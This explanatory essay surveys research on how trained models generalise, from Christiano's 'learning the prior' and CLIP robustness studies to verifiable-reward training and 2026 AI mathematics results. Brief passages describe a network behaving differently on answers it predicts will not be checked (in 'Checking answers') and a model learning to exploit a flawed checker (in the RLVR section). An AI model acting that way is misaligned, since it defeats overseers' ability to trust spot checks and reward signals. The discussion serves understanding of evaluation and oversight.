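People supply causal diagrams and physical laws as background knowledge. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to search for such knowledge. A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data. Christiano argues that ordinary training has a strange implicit prior, which depends on details such as which network settings are easiest to find, and that trained models may therefore generalise in ways people would not want.

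Let D be a set of examples with known answers and D* a set of new questions. Let Z be a text of background assumptions, such as a few forecasting models and estimates of important quantities. The proposal has four parts:

1. People read a candidate Z, take it to be true, and predict the answers to sample questions from D and D*. A network f learns to imitate their predictions.
2. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z).
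3. A search, which runs alongside the training of f, looks for the text Z* that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum is over the examples (x, y) in D.
4. The network f uses Z* to answer the questions in D*.

The network learns only what people would conclude from Z, so facts about the data can reach it only through Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that if the examples are independent, Z* is the text a person would consider most probable after taking all of D into account.

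Suppose people consider one text 100 times as plausible as another, but the less plausible text gives each right answer a probability of 0.8 and the more plausible one gives it 0.7. The more plausible text starts with an advantage of ln 100 = 4.6, and each example reduces it by ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.13, so after 35 examples the other text is more probable. When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the prior determines which one is preferred. For example, a person who knows about kinetic energy would prefer the parabola to the other curves through the three recorded stopping distances.

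The main difficulty is judging Z. People can evaluate a Z that is only a few pages long, but Christiano concedes that its forecasts would not even match those of a person who had spent years practising on D. To compete with ordinary training, Z might have to be at least as large as a library. He suggests that AI systems could help people judge it, for example by debating what follows from Z and citing short passages. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a single prediction may require only a small part of Z, while Prior(Z) requires an assessment of the whole text. A false assumption in an unread part could therefore affect many answers without making Z seem less plausible.

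The helpers could also face the original problem of distribution shift if they learn to assist people on questions from D and then have to assist on D*. When a commenter raised this, Christiano suggested training the helpers on questions from both sets, or training separate helpers for each.

Christiano later became less optimistic about very large texts and came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in 2022. If so, people would have to understand a neural network before they could judge its assumptions. Beth Barnes, who has also worked on the idea, said no version she knew of seemed likely to work in practice, though she thought the direction was right.

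### Checking answers

If people can use Z* to answer any question in D*, they can also check the network's answers. A developer can pick some of the deployed network's answers at random and compare them with what a person would conclude from Z*. This is a held-out test with cases from Q, so it works whatever the training data were. One could therefore argue that developers should aim for answers they can check, instead of training data that match the target.

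The developer doesn't have to wait for the true outcomes, because the reference answers come from a person with Z*. People could also save effort by checking the network's reasoning instead of working out each answer themselves, but then they might accept a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

Random checks can also miss rare failures. If a developer checks 1,000 answers and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, but a rate just under that would still produce about 3,000 errors in a million answers. Christiano agreed with a commenter that a network could pass such checks and still give a catastrophic answer on rare occasions. The checks also fail if the network can predict which answers the developer will examine, since it could then behave differently on the others.

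Even a perfect score would show only that the network agrees with people who believe Z*. If Z* gives the coefficient of friction for a dry road and the road is wet, those people and the network will both underestimate the stopping distance.

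## Does training on very broad data solve the problem?

A developer who can't know the target distribution in advance can try to train on almost everything. Companies have built image and language models this way, using hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or enormous amounts of web text, and these models often pass tests that narrowly trained models fail. A broadly trained model may generalise better, so the same shift reduces its accuracy less. Or its training distribution P may have grown to cover the test cases, so the test no longer involves much of a shift. Only the first explanation gives a reason to trust the model on cases that aren't in its training data.

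The best evidence comes from models that link images and text, because some of their training sets are public, which lets researchers search them, remove parts and retrain the models. In these experiments, both explanations are partly right.

### What makes CLIP robust

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. In a batch of image-caption pairs, let s_ij be the similarity between image i and caption j. Training minimises, for each image,

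−ln( e^(s_ii/T) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/T) ),

where T sets how strongly differences in similarity count, and minimises the matching expression for each caption. The loss is small when an image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. To classify a picture without further training, a developer writes captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and chooses the most similar one. This is called zero-shot classification.

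On the re-collected ImageNet photographs, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy, but CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's smaller drop in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test would be expected to be.

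| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness didn't |
| Captions during training | Train on the same 463,622 ImageNet images, with either captions or class labels | Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line |
| Wording of the captions at test time | Over 100 combinations of templates and class names | No more gain than from mixing in random guesses |
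| The loss function | Train on ImageNet with similar loss functions | Little or no gain |
| Which images | Train on 15 million Flickr images instead of ImageNet | Effective robustness rose |

The last result held even when the researchers barely used the captions. They first trained a network on the Flickr images alone, then taught it ImageNet's classes using images whose captions contained a class name. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and was about as robust. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. This doesn't show how the distribution helps, since training on a more varied collection can produce better features, and such a collection is also more likely to contain pictures like those in the test.

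### Removing images that resemble the test

ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's objects, is a hard test for a model trained on ImageNet because nearly all of its training images are photographs. The web, however, contains many drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model's accuracy on the sketches also rose with similarity, from 35% when the training set contained nothing similar to as much as 69% when it contained a copy.

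To see how much these images mattered, the researchers took a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4%. The remaining set was no more similar to any test sketch than ImageNet was.

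A model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A typical ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on photographs would get about 14%. Near-copies of the test images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the researchers acknowledged that removing these near-copies left many sketches of other subjects in the training set.

### Removing a whole style

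A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, removed the style itself from the training data. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that one of the pruned training sets from the earlier study still contained around 11 million renditions. They then collected 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and trained CLIP models on different mixtures of the same size.

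| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them, and its robustness fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. The ratio of the natural-only model's accuracy to the random-sample model's stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. CLIP had already seen this style in training, so the earlier result did not show that it could generalise to an unfamiliar one.

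Training on photographs still helped a little. A score of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

A training set of only photographs is arguably no longer broad, so Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues kept several styles and withheld one in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained much smaller CLIP models on photographs of every object, plus additions that varied between models, and tested them on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

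| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, such as paintings and clip art | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that are never answer options | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

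In this experiment, going from photographs alone to the full mixture raised accuracy by 24.8 points. Adding other styles but no sketches produced 10.6 of those points, which is generalisation in the full sense. The other 14.2 points required sketches. This split is rough, and the proportions would differ for another style. On very quick, crude drawings, the models failed even after training on all the other styles.

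Surprisingly, adding sketches of other objects slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that if every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of objects, a model can learn that sketches always show those objects. When they used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, this rule could no longer mislead the model, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. So partial coverage of a target can be worse than none if the model learns a false rule from it. Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP stayed more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures, which suggests that the training method matters somewhat more than Fang and colleagues thought.

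### Rare concepts and new combinations

Even a collection that contains everything contains very little of most things. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly objects, and counted how often each appeared in five training collections. An image counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. For models that classify or retrieve images, accuracy followed

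accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images with the concept).

Each further gain of b points in accuracy on a concept thus takes ten times as many images of it. If b were 5, a 15-point gain would take a thousand times as many. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and mostly the same concepts were rare in all of them, because they all came from the web.

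The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, so it isn't just an effect of near-copies. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap appeared to narrow for the larger models. Rarity may not cause all of the loss, because many rare concepts are also hard to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks like several other small brown snakes. Nobody varied how often the same concept appeared in the training data to separate the two effects.

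Combinations are a bigger obstacle to covering everything. The 21,718 common caption words in one study of LAION form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three. No dataset can contain examples of them all, so a broadly trained model has to combine things it has learned separately.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that CLIP can handle new combinations of objects from its training data. They selected photographs whose objects all appeared in the training data but never all together. When the task was to find the right photograph for a caption, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. Accuracy depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. By that measure, two objects with 1,000 training images each are as easy as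 one with 100,000 and one with 10, so a single rare object can make a combination hard.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less favourable result with a different measure. They scored each pair of words by its pointwise mutual information,

PMI = ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. If "broom" is in 1% of captions and "moon" in 2%, chance would put them together in 0.02%. If they share only 0.002% of captions, their PMI is ln 0.1 = −2.3. The researchers generated 200,000 images of such pairs and asked CLIP to name one of the objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest model and still 13.4 for the largest.

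These findings are compatible because Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, where even a new combination is usually a plausible scene, while Qu and Xie deliberately included very unlikely pairs. Qu and Xie's pictures were also generated, and an image generator may draw unlikely pairs less clearly, although they judged the pictures realistic. To check on real photographs, they pasted a small picture of a second object into ImageNet images, and an unlikely second object still lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. CLIP can recombine familiar objects, but it also identifies an object partly by what usually appears with it, much as the cow classifier used grass.

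Training on the pasted images reduced that gap from 10 points to 1. It made almost no difference on the generated images.

### Altered tasks for language models

A web-scale language model is harder to test this way, because companies seldom disclose its training text and few outsiders could afford to retrain it. In 2023, researchers instead took familiar tasks and changed a rule, for example by asking for addition in base 9 rather than base 10. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine. The procedure is the same in both bases, but people write far more sums in base 10.

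*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on the ordinary and altered versions of such tasks. A model might fail the altered version only because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler comprehension check. A suitable check for base 9 would be to ask which number follows 8 (the answer is 10). The study covered 11 altered tasks and models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

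The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when they passed the comprehension check and whether or not they were told to reason step by step. They still did better than chance in most cases, so their skill partly carried over to the new rule but also depended on practice with the usual one. A person who fully understands base 9 would probably also make more mistakes in it than in base 10, so a gap does not by itself show that a model lacks the general procedure.

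*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that weaknesses of this kind arise because a language model's behaviour reflects the problem it was trained to solve, which consists of a task (predicting the next word), a training distribution and an architecture. The researchers pointed out that this view can also make the models look more impressive. It is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode, even imperfectly, the cipher rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

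All these results describe models from 2023. They are weak evidence about current models, which have more training data and often also learn from automatically checked problems. Altered tasks are still a useful test because anyone can invent a new rule, although a published set of them can become training data.

Broad training gives language models a clear advantage when a rule changes, because they can read the new rule in their instructions. A predictor that receives only the digits faces a concept shift when the number base changes, but a language model can receive the base as part of its input. Zhao notes that a few examples in a prompt can also specify a labelling convention, a format or the vocabulary of a field. Prompting removes the need for retraining only if somebody knows what has changed and tells the model.

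### Whether written reasoning escapes the training distribution

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) hypothesizes that a chain of thought approximates the reasoning in the training examples, and so works only to the extent that new questions resemble them. The paper disputes the idea that familiar steps could lead a model to answers far from anything in its training data.

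The researchers tested the idea by training language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where they controlled all the data. They varied the task, length and format of the questions. For example, a model might learn to reverse a word and to shift its letters along the alphabet. A new task would combine the two operations in a way the training data never did, a new length would need more steps, and a new format would put the same request in different words. Performance broke down as the questions moved away from the training distribution, and the researchers called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside that distribution.

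As in the CLIP studies, a strength of the experiment is that the researchers knew exactly what was new to the models. Its weakness is that the models were trained only on a small artificial world. Narrow training gives a model little pressure to learn a general procedure, as Kempf and colleagues found when they added sketches without adding other styles. The result therefore shows that writing out steps does not by itself produce generalisation, but it doesn't show how far a broadly trained model can generalise. In 2026, Zhao still listed the effect of reasoning traces on extrapolation as an open question.

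### How researchers detect contamination

Contamination means that test material was in the training data. If the training set is public, researchers can search it for copies of the test material, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. If the training set is secret, they can compare a model's scores on the original test with its scores on newly written questions, as *Benchmark Inflation* does. Another method uses only the probabilities a model assigns to text.

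That method relies on the order of the questions in a published benchmark. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find it no more probable than a shuffled version. A model that has memorised part of the file may find the published order more probable. In its simplest form, the test counts how many of k shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, and calculates

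p = (1 + count) / (1 + k).

If 4 out of 999 shuffled versions are at least as probable, p is 0.005, which would be unlikely without exposure to the file.

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) shows that contamination results need careful interpretation. The test gave p below 0.01 for two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but 12 tests at that threshold have an 11% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The researchers traced the signal on PathVQA, a benchmark about microscope slides, to the way it groups questions by slide. A model could find that order more probable without having seen it before. They also searched for copies of the test images and checked every match by hand. The matches were the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients.

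Both methods look for copies, so a model that had trained on millions of similar scans, or on other questions in the same style, would pass as uncontaminated. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call this kind of overlap domain contamination, and in their experiments it mattered far more than copies did.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks meant to test how well people and machines handle problems they haven't practised. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive environments without instructions, so the solver must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, does not publish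 the environments it uses for verified scores. It calls them "semi-private" because a company's model necessarily receives them during a test.

The leading AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the foundation released it. Their very broad training data had not prepared them for environments that people could solve. This result applies only to the models of that time.

A low score can also come partly from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened. A model might work out the rules of an environment but lose track of a long session. Comparing models fairly requires using the same harness for all of them, though a harness made for one model gives a better idea of what that model can do.

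If the hidden environments stay hidden, a model can't get a high score by recalling the answers, so a high score would be strong evidence that it can do more than repeat solutions from its training data. It would not show that this kind of problem was new to the model. Once a format is public, developers can build thousands of similar environments and train models on them, and hiding the test set keeps only the test environments themselves out of the training data. To find out whether a model could do as well without that practice, someone would have to train a comparable model without any such games, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP without drawings. Only a few companies could do that for the largest models.

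ARC-AGI-3's designers also made sure that players can solve each environment from what they can observe in it. But the observations available to a doctor facing a new disease may not be enough to determine the answer.

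## Can a system generate the data it lacks?

A program that has the rules of chess can play against itself and work out who won, so it can produce as many examples as it needs without any record of human games. The same approach works wherever rules or an automatic checker can score an attempt. The system makes attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The system then makes better attempts, which become the training data for the next round.

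In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. The rules determine which pile sizes are wins for the player to move, so a program only has to work them out. A program that starts with random moves soon finds that one and two are wins. It can then learn that three is a loss, because every move from three leaves the opponent with one or two. After that it can learn that four and five are wins and six is a loss.

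### Self-play in chess and Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in this way. For each position, its neural network gives a probability p for every legal move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores possible continuations, guided by p and v, and returns a revised set of move probabilities π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

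(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where the sum runs over the legal moves (the full version also penalises large weights). The first term brings the estimates closer to the actual results. The second brings p closer to π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. The network can therefore improve without a stronger player to copy.

AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, stresses that one architecture mastered chess, shogi and Go, although nobody had managed to write good rules of thumb for Go.

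Self-play also determines which positions the program practises. In the stick game, a good player who starts with ten sticks takes one and leaves nine. Nine is a lost position, so in theory it makes no difference whether the opponent takes one or two. If the program always takes one when it is losing, its winning side will face piles of ten, eight, five and two, but never seven or four. Another player can take two from nine and leave the program with seven. The program may then make a mistake in a simple position, even after winning thousands of games from ten.

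Something similar happened in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that had learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a closed ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other strong programs that the opponent had not trained against, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

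KataGo's developers added such positions to the training data, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy. The program had too little practice in the positions its opponents chose. A faulty simulator or a shortage of games can't explain the failure, because Go's rules are exact and its data are unlimited.

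### Training on answers that a program can check

Language models can use the same loop on mathematics problems and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on scores from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known final answer, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker. It usually starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict large amounts of text. A common version works like this:

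1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. The checker gives each solution 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of the words in solutions with positive results and lowers it for the others.
5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

If two of eight solutions pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would almost always fail all eight times.

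The developer has to supply problems but not worked solutions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model produced the problems too. It wrote short programs and then tried to predict their outputs, infer their inputs, or reconstruct a program from examples, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. To encourage hard but solvable problems, the model earned a reward of 1 minus its average success rate for each problem it set, but nothing for a problem it always or never solved. The "zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the base model had already learned from human text and code.

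The loop also depends on an accurate checker, especially when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are correct, about 8% of accepted solutions are wrong. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, 91% of accepted solutions are wrong, and training would mostly teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes. A formal proof checker makes far fewer such mistakes than a short list of software tests. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business newspaper e15, argues that verified proofs therefore make excellent synthetic training data, whereas training on other models' unchecked output can degrade a model.

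### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything they couldn't already do. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p and the attempts are independent, that problem's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A high k can therefore show that a model is able to solve problems it usually fails on a single attempt.

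The following invented figures for two problems show how training can improve one measure and worsen the other.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, across several model families, training algorithms and benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the base models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training had made the good paths more likely but had lost some others.

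A model can do well on this measure by luck. If random guesses are right 1% of the time, 256 of them will include at least one correct answer 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by including programming tasks, where lucky guesses are rare, and by reading some of the successful math solutions.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the base model had been weakest. The two studies differ in their tasks and in the length and variety of training, so both results may be right for the conditions tested.

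Experiments with artificial tasks give a clearer answer because the researchers know what the model has already learned. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then improved its performance on longer combinations it had not practised. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the problems were just beyond what it could reliably do. The model also needed at least a little earlier exposure to another context before it could apply a skill there.

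These results suggest how a model can gain an ability by improving skills it already has. A base model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. But it would solve five-step problems 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, and strictly speaking it could produce the full solution, but too rarely to be useful. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the skill carries over to longer problems.

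Such practice doesn't help if the model lacks a step altogether. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this with guidance from a teacher. The researchers used pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, guided the model on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families scored higher than their base models on both pass@1 and pass@256. But the guidance was new information from outside, so the model did not generate all the data it lacked.

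The dispute also matters less when a checker is available after deployment. The base model in the table could solve both problems if a program tested 256 of its answers and returned one that passed. A user without a checker could not easily tell which of the 256 answers was right, and would do better with the trained model on problem A.

### Simulators turn theory into data

Robots need experience with physical objects, which is slow and expensive to collect. A simulator can supply it by calculating what would happen from physical laws and measured parameters. The braking formula is a very simple simulator. It could generate a million stopping distances overnight, and a network trained on them would learn how distance depends on speed. But if the formula always used the friction of a dry road, the network would be wrong about every wet road, no matter how many simulated stops it was trained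 on.

Developers often use domain randomisation, which varies the uncertain parameters during training so that real conditions fall within the simulated range. A braking system might be trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8. If it can't sense the friction, it must always allow for the worst case in that range, a stopping distance of 64 m at 60 km/h, although 37 m is enough on an ordinary dry road. A system that briefly brakes hard and measures a deceleration of 3.9 m/s² can infer that the coefficient is about 0.4 and allow 52 m. Neither system has been trained on ice with a coefficient of 0.1, where the car needs 158 m to stop.

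OpenAI used a more elaborate version in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while an ordinary algorithm chose the moves. The simulator varied features such as friction and the cube's size, and widened their ranges as the hand improved. The real hand completed 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest, which needed 26. The skill transferred from the simulator, but small errors accumulated over a long sequence.

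Real measurements can also be used to correct a simulator. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), University of Zurich researchers recorded real flights of Swift, an autonomous racing drone, and modelled how its movement and the accuracy of its position estimates differed from the simulation. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, it had trained for that particular track, and its developers noted that the human pilots coped better with crashes and changes in lighting. *ASAP* (2025) applied a similar idea to a humanoid robot's movements. The researchers ran a policy trained in simulation on the real robot, learned a correction for the mismatch between the two, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

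The simulator supplies the distribution P, and the physical world supplies Q. Success in simulation estimates R_P, and Δ is the remaining gap to reality. Measurements from a few real flights can correct a simulator that then produces years of practice. This works if the correction still holds for the manoeuvres the robot learns afterwards.

### Does each skill need its own training environment?

AI companies now build or buy training environments for office work and programming, each with tasks and a way to score them. One might contain a copy of an online shop, a list of things to order, and a program that checks the basket. The question is whether practice in many such environments produces a general ability or only the skills they cover.

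Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in December 2025 that the effort going into these environments is evidence that models lack general ability. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, developers have little reason to teach them in advance to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. If they won't, developers will have to anticipate an enormous number of small skills, many of them specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist who has to identify a type of cell in microscope slides. A laboratory could train a new employee to do this, but nobody would build a separate training pipeline for every such task in the economy.

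In an interview with Patel in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well to have the better career. He also suspected that researchers choose training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would make benchmark scores a poor guide to performance in ordinary work.

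Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, thinks environments are useful but doubts that reinforcement learning is a good way to learn from them. A long attempt may end in a single score for success or failure, which the algorithm applies to every step, including the mistakes in a successful attempt. A person would review what went well and what went badly. Karpathy has also argued that automation will advance fastest where attempts are easy to verify, so progress in mathematics and programming may be a poor guide to progress in other work.

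Earlier language models needed separate training for each task, but GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples because it had learned from such a wide range of text. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, predicts that models trained on thousands of varied environments will similarly transfer to new tasks. It estimates that this would take tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work. The company would profit if this were true, but the analogy is reasonable. It also fits the image experiments in which training on several other styles improved accuracy on sketches.

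Patel's argument is strongest for local knowledge. A new employee cannot work out from general skill where a particular company keeps its records, but can ask, and a model that is good at asking and remembering could do the same. If those skills transfer between workplaces, the model could do without a separate training environment for each one, without knowing everything in advance. Patel's inference from company behaviour is weaker, since a company might pay for practice in common software simply because it makes today's product more reliable.

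Published results don't settle the question. OpenAI built the model that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a general reasoning system, according to The Decoder, but outside experts questioned how far its results would extend to other fields. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *AI in math* that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Programming, like mathematics, has automatic checks, so automatic checking doesn't fully explain which skills improve most. A better test would be to withhold a whole family of environments from training, as researchers withheld drawings from CLIP, but companies have published few such tests of their largest models.

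### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for answers that go beyond the training data, because a program can check a proof even if nobody has seen one like it. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections make the two scores only roughly comparable, but they can't explain most of a rise that large.

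The problem writers already knew those answers, whereas open problems have no published solution for a model to reproduce. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark from open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and can exclude any question solved before a model's training cutoff. The training data may still include a paper that contains most of the argument, so solving an open problem does not guarantee that the model's idea was original.

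On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company's announcement, reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each family answers one of those problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them.

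Many of these results still need checking. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some of the proofs not written in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

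OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. It revised 14 more. The total of 17 could rise, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his own work. But nobody had yet verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

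A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, shows why. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thought the code contained a valid solution. OpenAI suggested that the model might have found two different proofs.

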